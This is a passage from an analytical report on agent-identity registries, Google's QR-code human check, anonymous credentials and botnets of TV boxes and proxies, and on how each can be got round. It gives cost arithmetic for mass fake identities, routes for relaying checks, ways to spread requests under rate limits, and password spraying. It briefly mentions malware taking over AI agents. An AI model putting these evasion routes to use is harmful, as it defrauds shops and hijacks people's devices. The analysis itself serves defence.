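Drake gives no prices for the hardware. Suppose a suitable security token costs $50, which is also roughly what the cheapest identity-checked Claude account was advertised for. Then:

10,000 identities × $50 = $500,000

The sovereign tier may be cheaper because it accepts any TPM with a certificate from an approved maker, including one in a used laptop with a broken screen. At an assumed $10 per working chip, 10,000 identities would cost $100,000, plus the labour of starting each machine.

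The cost per purchase is much lower because a reseller can use each identity many times. If 10,000 tokens each buy one pair of shoes at each of 20 releases, the hardware adds $2.50 to each pair. Quicker bans would raise this figure, but an identity banned at one shop still works at every other shop unless the shops share their ban lists.

The calculation looks better for Moltbook, where 1.5 million scarce identities at $50 each would have cost $75 million. Hardly anyone would have paid that to look popular. But the site would have had to refuse the three lower tiers, which would have excluded most agents on rented servers. If it had accepted software keys, the loop would have worked with only a little more effort. In May, Drake suggested that registrars start with a limit of 20 such enrolments per hour from one internet address. That allows 480 a day, so someone with 3,125 addresses could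 register 1.5 million agents in a day. Residential proxies supply addresses in bulk.

A rich attacker can buy many tokens. Douceur's first result applies to money as well as to computing power, so a party that can afford ten thousand tokens can pass as ten thousand parties. Tokens for the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February accusations would have cost $1.2 million, which a large AI company could afford.

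The May version went further, arguing that the need for separate devices made large-scale identity fraud "economically infeasible". The October version drops that phrase. In it, Drake relies on identities being "costly to obtain and accountable once used" and disclaims any fixed ratio of identities to devices.

The new position is easier to defend, but its claim about cost is stronger than its claim about accountability. Cost deters anyone who would gain less from an identity than it costs. "Accountable" has a narrow meaning here, because registrars don't have to collect the operator's name or contact details, and the registry's record may not include them. If the payment for Dana's shoes fails, the shop knows which identity placed the order and can refuse it next time, but it may have nobody to bill. As with throwaway domains, a bad record deters only someone who wants to keep using the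 identity.

### Registrars that lie and makers that certify again

The calculations above assume that registrars check the chips. A dishonest registrar could skip the checks and send the registry 10,000 invented fingerprints. Each fingerprint is a string of 64 letters and digits that looks random, so the registry can't tell an invented one from a real one. The reseller's cost would fall from $500,000 to whatever the registrar charged.

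Drake concedes that the central list does not limit the damage in this case. Drake had written in May that the list would prevent a registrar from giving one device several identities in the shared registry. That is true only if the registrar reports the device's real fingerprint each time.

A dishonest registrar could also harm people who have never dealt with it, by reserving the fingerprints of their chips. Even fraudulent reservations are permanent, so the rightful owner could never enrol the chip. Security tokens look especially exposed, because their fingerprints come from a maker's name and a serial number. A registrar that has seen one serial number can guess the neighbouring ones and reserve those tokens' fingerprints before anyone buys them.

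Under the draft, the governance body audits registrars and can remove one that cheats, after which its customers have to move to another. The registry can mark the suspicious identities but not delete them. Until someone notices the cheating, the shop's best protection is to accept credentials only from registrars it has reason to trust, perhaps because they are in a country where it could sue them. Drake recommends thinking about registrars this way. The shop then depends on the honesty of a company it has chosen, as it does when it trusts OpenAI to keep its users apart.

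Chip makers have a similar power. A TPM has a command that replaces its seed, which gives it a new endorsement key. The new key can be used for enrolment only if the maker certifies it, and the same chip can then support a second identity. Drake therefore guarantees one identity per certified seed, and the draft doesn't limit how often a maker may certify a new key.

A maker could cause this trouble without acting dishonestly, for example by certifying reset chips as a convenience for repair shops without considering an agent registry. Douceur warned about this kind of dependence in 2002. His example was a storage system that used internet addresses to tell computers apart. A privacy feature that let computers choose more of their own addresses could weaken that system.

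### Used laptops and infected ones

Whoever has a chip can use its identity. If Dana sells her laptop without first closing the agent's identity or moving it to another device, the buyer can act as her agent wherever services recognise it. Wiping the disk doesn't prevent this, because the chip can recreate the signing key from its seed.

If she remembers, the registry still keeps the chip's fingerprint reserved, so the buyer can't enrol the chip at the sovereign tier. As more laptops pass through the registry, a growing share of second-hand machines will have chips that are already reserved, and their owners, who tend to have less money, will need to buy a token.

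A dealer in used computers could exploit this. If 10,000 laptops pass through his warehouse in a year, he can enrol each chip, use its identity for a shoe release and sell the machine a week later. Each identity takes him a few minutes' work and no extra hardware. The draft doesn't discuss this case, but its rules wouldn't prevent it.

Reputations can be sold in the same way. The registry doesn't allow identity transfers, but a seller can mail a token with three years of good reports to the highest bidder. The shop would see the same key and record, even though a different person controlled the token.

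While malware is on Dana's laptop, it can also sign with the chip, as it could with Ganesan's authenticator. Drake leaves this to other layers of security. The registry adds only a clear record of which identity acted, and that record would point to Dana's agent. An attacker who controls many people's computers could also enrol chips that their owners had never used, without buying any hardware.

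### One list for everybody

A chip can be limited to one identity only if there is a single registry. The May version let companies run their own registries, so a device could enrol once in each and get several identities. Drake has since dropped that option, leaving one worldwide registry and a separate one for testing.

This gives one organisation a great deal of responsibility. If it goes offline, nobody can enrol, and if someone takes control of it, every service that relies on it is affected. Drake proposes that the registry deposit encrypted copies of its records so that a successor could take over, and argues that competing lists would defeat the purpose. That argument is sound as far as counting goes, but it also means that a country or company that distrusts the operator can't set up an alternative without weakening the count for everyone.

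The rules don't let the registry, the registrars or the governance body delete an identity or reassign it. An operator therefore can't lose an agent's identity because a competitor complained, but a proven fraudster also keeps his, and each service must decide for itself whether to refuse him.

The scheme harms privacy more than availability. An agent's identity stays the same at every service and never expires, so two shops can compare records and see that the same agent visited both. Drake intends this, and the May version argued that people deserve pseudonyms because of their dignity and freedom of expression, but that machines do not. However, Dana's agent buys what Dana wants, so a permanent record of its visits is largely a record of her shopping. The October version acknowledges that an identifier can indirectly expose a user.

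Drake's draft allows for an agent to prove it has a scarce chip without revealing which one, but the shop then couldn't count repeat visits, as with Direct Anonymous Attestation. A separate code for each shop, like the temporary identifier in Android's specification, would avoid this, but the draft doesn't define one.

The list is also sensitive because, if it leaked, anyone could try to match identities to devices. This would be easy for security tokens, because an ordinary computer can hash every eight-digit serial number in a few minutes and compare the results with the leaked fingerprints. Drake requires the registry to encrypt the fingerprints and keep them out of public answers.

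### One author, one registrar and two services

The proposal is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF. No working group has adopted it, and it expires on 30 April 2027 unless Drake renews it. The governance body doesn't exist yet.

Drake runs 1id.com, the only registrar the draft lists, and a test version of the registry. Drake also runs both services the draft lists as users: MailPal, which provides email for agents, and geek.au, a chat site for agents. In May, Drake reported just over 20 test identities and 309 email accounts. The draft's October version gives no numbers.

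One person fills every role, so nobody has tested the parts of the design that depend on separate organisations watching each other. Two competing registrars have never tried to enrol the same chip, and no outside auditor has had to catch a false fingerprint. The five-step TPM procedure has also run only as an experiment, on four TPMs, and 1id.com still enrols chips with an older method.

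## Proving that a person is present: Google's QR-code check

The shop could use Drake's registry to confirm that each agent identity has its own chip, but not whether a person is present. Websites have long used CAPTCHA puzzles to check for people. In April 2026 Google announced a check that uses the visitor's phone instead. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes it as a way to prove "human presence" when a session looks fraudulent. The check is part of Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which also measures how many agents visit a site and lets the site set rules for them.

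### From the QR code to the phone

Suppose Dana's agent uses a browser on a rented server, and the shop protects its checkout with Fraud Defense. Pieced together from Google Cloud's *Select challenge types* and Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*, the check works roughly like this:

1. Fraud Defense gives the session a risk score. The shop's rules can use that score, the IP address or the identity of a verified bot to decide whether to show a challenge.
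2. The checkout page shows a QR code. If the visitor is already on a phone, it shows a button instead.
3. Someone scans the code with a compatible phone.
4. The phone carries out a verification in its trusted execution environment. On Android, the person also presses "Confirm verification".
5. The shop's server gets the result and decides whether to let the session continue.

Google doesn't describe step 4 in any more detail. GrapheneOS's *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops* argues that the purpose is hardware attestation, using Play Integrity on Android and Apple's equivalents on iPhones. Kushnir (2026), in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, states as a fact that the check uses Play Integrity. This is a reasonable guess, because the check needs Google Play services, through which Android apps get Play Integrity verdicts. But, as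 the news site CyberInsider noted in May, Google has not publicly presented the check as a hardware attestation requirement.

GrapheneOS also reports that the check currently works on its operating system if the user installs a restricted copy of Google Play. Play Integrity denies GrapheneOS the "device" verdict, so the check apparently doesn't require that verdict yet. This counts against the strictest version of the guess. Kushnir, however, claims that the check does require the verdict and that GrapheneOS fails it.

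### What a scan could prove

Even if the phone gives the shop a flawless attestation, a successful scan shows only that a qualifying phone took part.

The phone that scans the code may be far from the browser that displays it. Dana's agent, running in a data centre, could send her a screenshot of the code to scan at home. A reseller's bots can likewise send their codes to a rack of phones or to people he pays. When someone uses a phone to log in on a laptop with a passkey, a similar problem is addressed by requiring the two devices to be within Bluetooth range. Google's published steps include no such test, and adding one would stop Dana from helping her agent this way.

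The person holding the phone may not know what the scan is for. A reseller could copy the shop's QR code onto a page that offers free films, and a visitor who scanned it "to continue" might pass the check for the reseller. Kushnir cites a security professional who doubts that anyone can teach ordinary employees to tell a real code from a phishing one.

The check may also be passed without a person present. Google's steps include pressing a button, which a machine can do, with no mention of a fingerprint or PIN. Kushnir expects bot operators to point cameras at screens and says a suitable Android phone costs about $30.

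Zhen's stated aim is to make automated fraud "economically unviable", and whether the check does so depends on how many scans Google allows each phone. The cost per scan is the price of the phone divided by the number of scans it completes before Google stops accepting it:

- one scan a minute for 30 days: $30 ÷ 43,200 = 0.07 cents
- ten scans a day for 30 days: $30 ÷ 300 = 10 cents
- one scan per shoe release, for ten releases: $30 ÷ 10 = $3

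Google's description of the challenge mentions no limit per phone, although Play Integrity already reacts to phones with excessive activity. A limit of ten checks a day per phone would ruin a business that posts spam for a fraction of a cent per message, but even a strict limit would hardly bother someone who makes $100 on each pair of shoes he resells.

### Why Google wants to replace the puzzles

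Google Cloud warns that automation or click farms, which pay people to solve challenges, can sometimes beat picture and audio puzzles. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) states that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposes device attestation, so it has no reason to exaggerate Google's case.

Mozilla also says that when puzzles fail, websites make visitors register, ask for an email address or refuse anyone who uses a VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address. A two-second scan that didn't give the shop the visitor's name would be less intrusive than any of these.

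Google has tested another replacement, in which the visitor waves at a webcam and software tracks 21 points on the hand. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* that testers fooled it by feeding a stock image of a person waving into a program that imitates a camera. A website can't distinguish a real webcam from such a program. Secure hardware in a phone can sign the phone's answer with a key that software on a laptop doesn't have, which is the best argument for involving the phone.

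### The comparison with Web Environment Integrity

Many critics see the check as the return of Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which Google engineers proposed in May 2023. Under WEI, a website could ask the browser for a signed token, and the operating system or another approved attester would vouch for the device and its software. Mozilla objects that users would have lost control both to the attester, which would decide which devices to approve, and to the website, which would decide which software to accept. A new browser on nobody's list would have had almost no chance of succeeding.

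That November, Google's Android team announced in *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) that Chrome was no longer considering WEI and that the team would instead test a narrower system for media players inside Android apps.

GrapheneOS argues that the QR code achieves the same thing in a different way. Most desktop computers can't give Google the kind of attestation a phone can, so a phone provides it for them. Google runs reCAPTCHA and sets the certification rules for Android phones, which include bundling its Chrome browser. If websites required the scan, Google and Apple could decide which phones people need to use much of the web. Google and Apple had not responded by 10 May, according to Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026).

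The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calls the check "every bit as bad as WEI was". EFF fears that attestation lets a website turn visitors away until they switch off their ad blocker. That was a serious danger with WEI, which would have examined the environment the browser runs in on the visitor's own machine. The objection is weaker against the QR check, which examines a separate phone and lets Dana use any browser on her laptop. The objection about phones still fully applies, because a shop that required the scan would exclude anyone without a suitable phone.

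Several of the critics have a commercial interest in opposing the check. Kushnir's article promotes Private Captcha, a competing product, and Friendly Captcha's *Google Cloud Fraud Defense* comes from another rival. GrapheneOS makes a competing operating system. EFF sells no competing product and reaches much the same conclusion, so commercial interest can't explain all of the opposition.

Kushnir's article is the least reliable of these. Kushnir says Google withdrew WEI after three weeks, but it took about six months. Kushnir also recommends computing puzzles as an alternative, wrongly claiming that the work they require of a bot farm rises exponentially. A thousand puzzles take a thousand times as much work as one, and Douceur showed that such puzzles achieve little against a party with fast machines.

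The article's privacy objection deserves more attention. Kushnir argues that Google learns from every successful scan which device visited which site and when. Google could collect this, since it runs the check and most Android phones are signed in to a Google account, but Kushnir gives no evidence that it keeps such a record. Kushnir also assumes that attestation must expose a permanent hardware identity, which is wrong because Android has short-lived attestation keys that don't expose one.

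### Getting in without an approved phone

People who can't complete the QR-code check can currently choose a visual or audio puzzle instead, according to Google's support page, which calls the check "an experimental challenge type in Preview." In May, CyberInsider reported critics' claims that people without approved devices would lose access to websites, but the check doesn't work that way at present. According to the page, it works on Android phones with a recent version of Google Play services, and on iPhones and iPads with iOS 15 or later, some of which need an extra app.

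An earlier copy of Google's page appears to lack this notice, so the first critics may not have seen it, but the puzzles were already available. According to CyberInsider, the storage company MEGA warned in May that Google might eventually remove them.

MEGA's warning is only a prediction, but keeping the picture puzzles could weaken the QR-code check. If agents can solve these puzzles, an agent that meets a QR code can click "Visual" and solve one instead. The shop could treat a session that passed this way as riskier, perhaps by holding the order for review. Without a measure like this, the check will stop few capable bots until Google or the shop removes the puzzles, which would make the critics' claim true.

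### Proving that a phone is genuine without naming it

Cryptographic methods can confirm that a visitor passed a check while revealing much less about the device. In one such method, Direct Anonymous Attestation, the phone's chip holds a secret number *f*. An issuer confirms that the chip is genuine and signs *f* without seeing it. When the shop sends a challenge, the chip answers with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the chip holds a signed secret without revealing the secret or the signature. The shop can't tell whether two proofs came from the same phone.

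Privacy Pass uses tokens instead. Its designers created it in 2018 to spare users of the Tor anonymity network from repeated CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that Privacy Pass relies on blind signatures, in which the issuer signs a message it can't read. The following example uses small numbers, and every result is the remainder after division by 33. The issuer's public key is 3 and its private key is 7.

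1. Dana's browser picks a random message, which here is 5, and a random disguise, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer confirms that Dana has passed the check. It signs by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28, and returns the 28.
3. The browser removes the disguise: 28 ÷ 2 = 14. The token is the pair (5, 14).
4. The browser later gives the token to the shop, which computes 14³. This leaves 5, so the signature is valid. The shop also makes sure that nobody has used the 5 before.

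The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the shop sees 5 and 14. A different message with a different disguise would also have produced the 7, so the issuer and the shop can't match their records even if they cooperate. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Apple has used Privacy Pass in its Private Access Tokens since 2022. An Apple device that passes attestation gets a limited batch of tokens to use at websites that would otherwise show a CAPTCHA. The tokens can hide which device a user has. Mozilla approves of this privacy and of the limit on tokens, but objects that users still need a device on which Apple decides what software is acceptable. The system also requires that the party that checks the device and the party that signs the tokens not share what they know. GrapheneOS also objects to the system.

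### How anonymity hides a rack of phones

Privacy Pass keeps the reseller's phones anonymous as well as Dana's. If each phone may collect 100 tokens an hour, a reseller with 20 phones can give his bots 2,000 tokens an hour, and the shop can't tell whether the tokens came from 2,000 customers or 20 phones. Fully anonymous attestation is worse because it lacks even the hourly limit.

The shop needs its own limit for each phone. Ordinary Privacy Pass tokens can't provide one, because Dana could use all 100 there. They also can't be cancelled individually, so a visitor caught misbehaving can continue until the tokens run out.

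Direct Anonymous Attestation has an option for this. Along with its proof, the chip sends a pseudonym

*P* = *B*^*f*

where *B* is a number computed from the shop's name and the calculation again keeps only a remainder. The same chip always produces the same *P* at the same shop, so a second order stands out. Another shop has a different *B*, so it gets an unrelated pseudonym, as with Android's temporary identifier.

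Cloudflare describes two newer schemes that limit use without a lasting pseudonym. With Anonymous Rate-limited Credentials, a phone gets one credential and can use it up to *N* times at each site. If *N* is 1 and the issuer gives each phone only one credential for the release, each phone can buy one pair. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, the credential contains a hidden counter. At each visit, the site checks that the counter is high enough and returns a new credential with a new balance, which can be lower if the visitor behaved badly. The site never learns the balance. The visitor must wait for the new credential before making another request, which would slow an agent that sends many requests at once.

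These limits could also let a shop restrict one ChatGPT user without blocking the rest. Cloudflare suggests the AI company could let each logged-in customer obtain a fixed number of tokens. The shop could then limit each customer without learning who they are, provided the AI company doesn't hand out too many tokens.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) extends the idea to companies' own bots. A bot registers with an approved organisation, which might require a $100 payment or proof that the operator is a real company. At each new site, the bot proves that it holds a valid registration and sends a value derived from the site's name and the current time window. If the bot tries to enrol again within that window, the value is the same, so the site can refuse the second attempt. This would suit the Consumer Reports bot that came up in Montréal, because a shop could limit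 its requests but not single it out for different prices.

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that the site loses the ability to keep a list of individual bots to admit or block, and to audit what any one bot has done. They also warn that if registration is easy, one bot can obtain several credentials.

### Limits without special hardware

Mozilla argues that a website can set limits without a phone maker's approval, using anything that is hard for an attacker to get in bulk, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or a well-kept email account. Its proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), would let any organisation that has such evidence vouch for its users. For example, a VPN company could vouch for its subscribers so that websites could limit each one separately instead of blocking them all.

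Dana's browser would collect endorsements as she used the web normally. At the shoe shop, it would exchange one for a credential with a hidden counter, like Cloudflare's. The shop would learn that an organisation it trusts had vouched for her, but not which one. Her agent could carry her credential and would then have the same access as she does, but any penalty for the agent's behaviour would fall on her.

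Hiding the source of an endorsement protects Dana from a shop that might draw conclusions from her choice of VPN, but it also helps the reseller. The shop can't give visitors with better endorsements a higher starting limit, because that would reveal the source. Mozilla concludes that the limit has to suit the weakest organisation on the shop's list, and a reseller would go to that one. He could also get endorsements from several organisations and pose as several customers, since the shop can't see that they all vouched for the same man. A visitor with no endorsement might still get a credential by solving a CAPTCHA, so PACT has a weak fallback much like the one in Google's check.

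Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are working on PACT with Mozilla, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. In July, engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare submitted a first technical draft to the IETF, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026). No working group has adopted it, and Mozilla acknowledges that the design still needs a rigorous security and privacy analysis. Google is helping to develop an alternative to device attestation while selling a QR-code check that critics believe depends on device attestation.

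### One credential per person

The shop allows one pair per customer, but a customer with three phones and two VPN subscriptions could pose as several people. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes counting people directly, with an issuer that would give each person at most one credential. The holder could use it anywhere, under a different pseudonym for each service. Neither the services nor the issuer could connect those pseudonyms, even by pooling their records.

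Dana might enrol at a government office, which would check that she is a real person and hasn't enrolled before, then add her public key to a list. When she opened an account at the shop, her phone would prove that it holds the private key for one of the listed public keys, without revealing which one. It would also send a pseudonym that works like *P*. The shop would refuse a second account with the same pseudonym, so Dana couldn't open another account by using another phone.

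The issuer has to recognise people who come back for a second credential. Passports are imperfect for this because some people have two. World ID, the best-known attempt at such a credential, avoids this problem by comparing scans of people's irises, but this requires collecting biometric data from everybody. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of online life. A person could then obtain a credential from each, and a shop that accepted four issuers might sell four pairs to one customer.

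Even a perfect issuer controls only who receives a credential. The holder can still lend it or sell it, as people have sold the use of their faces and passports to others trying to pass Anthropic's identity check. Short expiry dates or a face scan at every use would keep the seller involved and raise the price, but wouldn't prevent the sale. The privacy rules also make sales harder to spot. If one seller's credential is used to buy shoes, concert tickets and game consoles at the same moment, each shop sees a different pseudonym, so each purchase looks like it comes from an ordinary customer.

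Once a reseller has used the credential at a shop, the seller can't open an account there, and after a ban neither of them can get a new credential from that issuer. This might deter Dana from selling, but not someone who never planned to shop there.

Adler and colleagues also want people to be able to vouch for AI agents that act for them, which would let Dana's agent buy the shoes while she sleeps. But a reseller could buy a credential and have his agent use it the same way, and the shop would receive an equally valid proof.

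## Genuine devices under another's control: botnets

Unlike people who sell the use of their passports or credentials, the owners of devices in a botnet usually don't know that an attacker is using their devices, and the attacker doesn't have to pay them.

A botnet of genuine devices is harder to deal with than a crowd of fake accounts. A reseller who opens five hundred accounts at a shop tends to leave links between them, such as a shared payment card. If he sends his orders through five hundred infected TV boxes, the shop sees orders from five hundred real homes. If he also uses the owners' accounts, it sees real customers with years of purchases behind them. The shop can correctly conclude that the homes and accounts belong to different people and still miss that one party is placing all the orders.

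### BADBOX 2.0

Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes BADBOX 2.0 as the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs, with over 10 million devices. TechRadar's *Google sues alleged hackers behind BadBox 2.0 botnet* lists TV boxes, tablets, projectors and car entertainment systems among the infected devices. Many came with the malware already installed, so their owners didn't have to click on anything suspicious to be infected.

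Estimates of the botnet's size vary widely. A case study from Claremont Graduate University (2025) reports that researchers estimated it at more than a million devices in January 2025, with over a third of those observed in Brazil. Google's July figure is about ten times higher. Investigators can count only the devices whose traffic they see, so the botnet didn't necessarily grow tenfold in six months.

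The operators used the devices for ad fraud, in which a device loads hidden ads and advertisers pay for ads that no person saw. They also rented out the owners' internet connections. HUMAN Security, an anti-fraud company that investigated the botnet, found that a group called MoYu sold this access through a service named IpMoYu.

HUMAN's countermeasures made the ad fraud less profitable until the operators gave it up. In July 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed people in a federal court in New York. A lawsuit against unidentified people abroad is unlikely to recover much money, but a court order can help a company cut off the servers that control a botnet.

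### Renting a home address

A residential proxy sends a customer's traffic out through somebody else's home connection. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks*, a public notice from March 2026, warns that criminals use such proxies to hide who and where they are. If the reseller rents one, his request to the shop travels like this:

1. He sends the request to the proxy company.
2. The company passes it to software on a device in someone's home, such as a TV box that belongs to Dana's neighbour.
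3. The TV box sends the request to the shop.
4. The shop replies to the TV box, which passes the reply back to the reseller.

The shop sees only the neighbour's internet address, and the reseller can use a different home for his next request. Some people knowingly install proxy software in return for a small payment, but cheap TV boxes often come with it already installed. Krebs on Security (2026) lists content scrapers, ticket scalpers and outright criminals among the customers.

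The Chinese proxy service IPIDEA sold its proxies under 13 brands. It advertised more than 6.1 million addresses, The Hacker News (2026) reported. In one week of January 2026, over 550 of the hostile groups that Google tracks used IPIDEA's addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. Google then took down much of the network's infrastructure. It also removed from Android hundreds of apps that contained IPIDEA's code, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red*.

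Proxy companies often route traffic through the same homes. Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) quotes Google's finding that their networks overlap significantly, probably because the companies resell each other's access. In the same minute, one home's address might carry the resident's own shopping, a scraper's requests and two scalpers' orders. A site that counts addresses could mistake these four parties for one customer, and could also mistake one scalper using five hundred addresses for five hundred customers.

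### How Kimwolf spread through the proxies

Kimwolf's operators used residential proxies to build a botnet. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that many proxy services did too little to stop customers from sending requests to other devices inside the home. An attacker could rent a TV box as a proxy, reach the home network through it, and look for other devices to infect. Home routers normally block connections from outside, but these commands came from a device already on the network. Many cheap TV boxes and digital photo frames accept any such command without a password.

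According to Palo Alto Networks, Kimwolf's operators began infecting other kinds of internet-connected devices in August 2024, under the name Aisuru, and moved on to Android TV boxes around August 2025. Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy networks, estimated that Kimwolf had at least 2 million devices. Its operators used them to flood websites and networks with traffic. After Synthient published its research in January 2026, dozens of proxy services fixed the vulnerability, which broke Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

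Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Kimwolf's operators also claimed to have access to the control panel of BADBOX 2.0. If they did, a second group could have sent commands to millions of devices it had not infected. A shop that knew which group had infected a TV box would still not know who was using it.

### Five networks and what happened to them

Two more takedowns followed in 2026. In July the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service run by the Nasdaq-listed Israeli company Alarum Technologies. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) reports that NetNut's software ran on a botnet called Popa. Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control the devices (Google, 2026).

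In late October, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of TV boxes, built the backdoor into its own products and sold access to criminals.

| Network | Reported size | How devices joined | Main uses | Action against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0 | Over 10 million devices | Often through malware installed before sale | Ad fraud, residential proxies | Google sued in July 2025 |
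| IPIDEA | 6.1 million addresses advertised | Through proxy code in apps and devices | Residential proxies | Google disrupted it in January 2026 |
| Kimwolf | At least 2 million devices | Through other people's residential proxies | Floods of traffic | Proxy services closed the hole in 2026 |
| NetNut (Popa) | At least 2 million devices | Through proxy software on smart TVs and streaming boxes | Scraping, ad fraud, account takeovers | The FBI seized its domains in July 2026 |
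| XCPE | Over 1.3 million TV boxes | Through a backdoor from the manufacturer | Ad fraud, residential proxies, more malware | Google and partners cut off its servers in October 2026 |

These figures can't be added together because one device can belong to several networks. Google says IPIDEA's code helped add devices to botnets including BADBOX 2.0 and Kimwolf. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) notes that some XCPE boxes ran three proxy programs at once. One XCPE module was called Moyu. If the name refers to the group behind IpMoYu, that group was still in business long after Google's lawsuit.

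### What attestation can stop

An attacker can route outside traffic through a hijacked device's home IP address, use the accounts its owner is logged in to, or use the device's chip to produce signatures. Attestation helps to a different degree in each case.

| Use of the device | What the shop sees | What attestation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lending its address | A real home connection | Make the attacker supply a genuine device, which can be anywhere |
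| Using its owner's accounts | A real customer | Expose an uncertified or modified device |
| Asking its chip to sign | A real device with the right key | Nothing, if the infected device passes the check |

Suppose the shop accepts orders only from its Android app and requires Play Integrity's "device" verdict. A TV box that only forwards traffic doesn't have to pass the check, because the shop is checking the phone that places the order. The reseller needs a certified phone or a way to relay the check to one, which costs him something. But he can send each of that phone's orders through a different home's connection, and the attestation doesn't reveal that the IP address isn't the phone's own.

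The check works much better if the attacker wants to shop from the TV box itself. Google describes the BADBOX 2.0 devices as uncertified, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that most of the devices Kimwolf found by scanning home networks were unofficial TV boxes without Play Protect certification. Uncertified boxes can't get the "device" verdict, so the shop would block more than 10 million hijacked devices, though they could still relay other devices' traffic. This is a strong point in attestation's favour, although few Android apps seem to request a verdict.

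XCPE is a harder case. *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals* (Arntz, 2026) describes the infected boxes as certified. Videostrong got past Google's tests by loading the malicious code only after the device's first start. Google has since closed that gap and banned the company from making certified devices. The ban indicates that Videostrong had some certified products, but it doesn't establish that all 1.3 million boxes were certified.

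If the manufacturer is also the attacker, the shop can receive an accurate attestation of a locked device with a "verified" boot state, running its original software, which contains the backdoor. Google's tests are supposed to prevent this, but the shop cannot repeat them independently.

XCPE's operators took account details, watched the screen and sent false keystrokes, in addition to using the device's address, according to *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026). A hardware-held key would stop them from copying a login to another machine, but not from making a purchase on the owner's own device.

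Similar malware has turned up on phones. *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender found malware called Midnight Mimosa preinstalled on thousands of phones in more than 150 countries. It can install other apps and grant them permissions without the owner's approval. The investigators mainly saw it used for ad fraud, but malware with these powers could install the shop's real app, open an account and have the phone's chip sign the registration. If the phone were certified, the shop would get an attestation that had been neither leaked nor relayed.

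Even so, a botnet of phones that pass attestation is harder to assemble than one of uncertified TV boxes. Bitdefender observed thousands of infected phones over roughly two years, but many were white-label or counterfeit models that might fail attestation. An attacker who needs certified phones has far fewer devices to choose from than the operators of BADBOX 2.0 had.

### When the hijacked machine runs an agent

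If an infected computer runs an AI agent, the attacker can use the agent too. Dana's agent may already have a payment key, a registered identity and her permission to shop overnight. Malware that can instruct the agent doesn't need to inject keystrokes, and an order placed at four in the morning wouldn't look odd.

The Nx malware and the Shai-Hulud worm tampered with AI coding tools on developers' machines. But both were designed mainly to steal credentials, and neither is known to have kept thousands of agents under common control.

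An attacker could have used Moltbook's exposed database to post as every registered agent without infecting any computers, which would have been closer to a botnet of agents. A shop that accepts agents from a large platform faces the same danger, because a break-in at the platform could put every customer's agent under one party's control at once, while the agents still had valid signatures and separate human owners.

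### Half a million requests within the limit

Suppose a service allows each device 20 requests a day, and an attacker controls 50,000 devices. He has each one make 10 requests:

50,000 devices × 10 requests = 500,000 requests a day

Every device stays at half its limit. As with the accounts used against Claude, a lower limit would restrict honest customers too.

A larger botnet can send the same total with fewer requests from each device. At 500,000 requests a day, each of XCPE's 1.3 million boxes would average one request every 2.6 days, and each of the 6.1 million addresses that IPIDEA advertised would average one every 12 days. Any rate limit strict enough to catch this would also block ordinary users.

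An operator of fake accounts can spread requests in the same way but has to pay for each account. A botnet operator uses hardware, electricity and internet connections that the devices' owners pay for. Anyone can rent part of a botnet, so an attacker doesn't need to build one. Douceur's warning about parties with greater resources also applies when an attacker takes those resources from other people.

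An attacker who can send 500,000 requests a day to login pages can use them for password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts so that no account gets enough wrong guesses to lock. At a hypothetical success rate of one guess in 2,000, the attacker would get into 250 accounts a day. Google's investigators saw password spraying through IPIDEA's proxies.

### Detecting coordination

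Since each device looks normal, the service has to look for patterns across devices. Some methods for linking fraudulent accounts still work, such as comparing prompts or timing. Looking for shared payment cards or sign-up details doesn't help if the attacker uses the owners' existing accounts.

Timing can sometimes expose a residential proxy. When a visitor connects, the shop's server exchanges a short greeting with the machine at the visitor's address and then sets up encryption with the visitor's software. For Dana at her laptop, both replies take about the same time. If the neighbour's TV box is forwarding for a reseller on another continent, the box might answer the greeting in 20 milliseconds, while the encryption reply comes from the reseller's computer and takes 200. The attacker can shrink the gap by renting proxies near his own servers, and the test fails if the malware runs the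 shopping software on the box itself. Some company networks also produce a similar gap for honest employees.

A service can also buy a list of known proxy addresses from a company like Synthient. These lists go out of date quickly. IPIDEA, for example, advertised 69,000 new addresses a day. A match also doesn't show whether the neighbour or a stranger sent a particular request.

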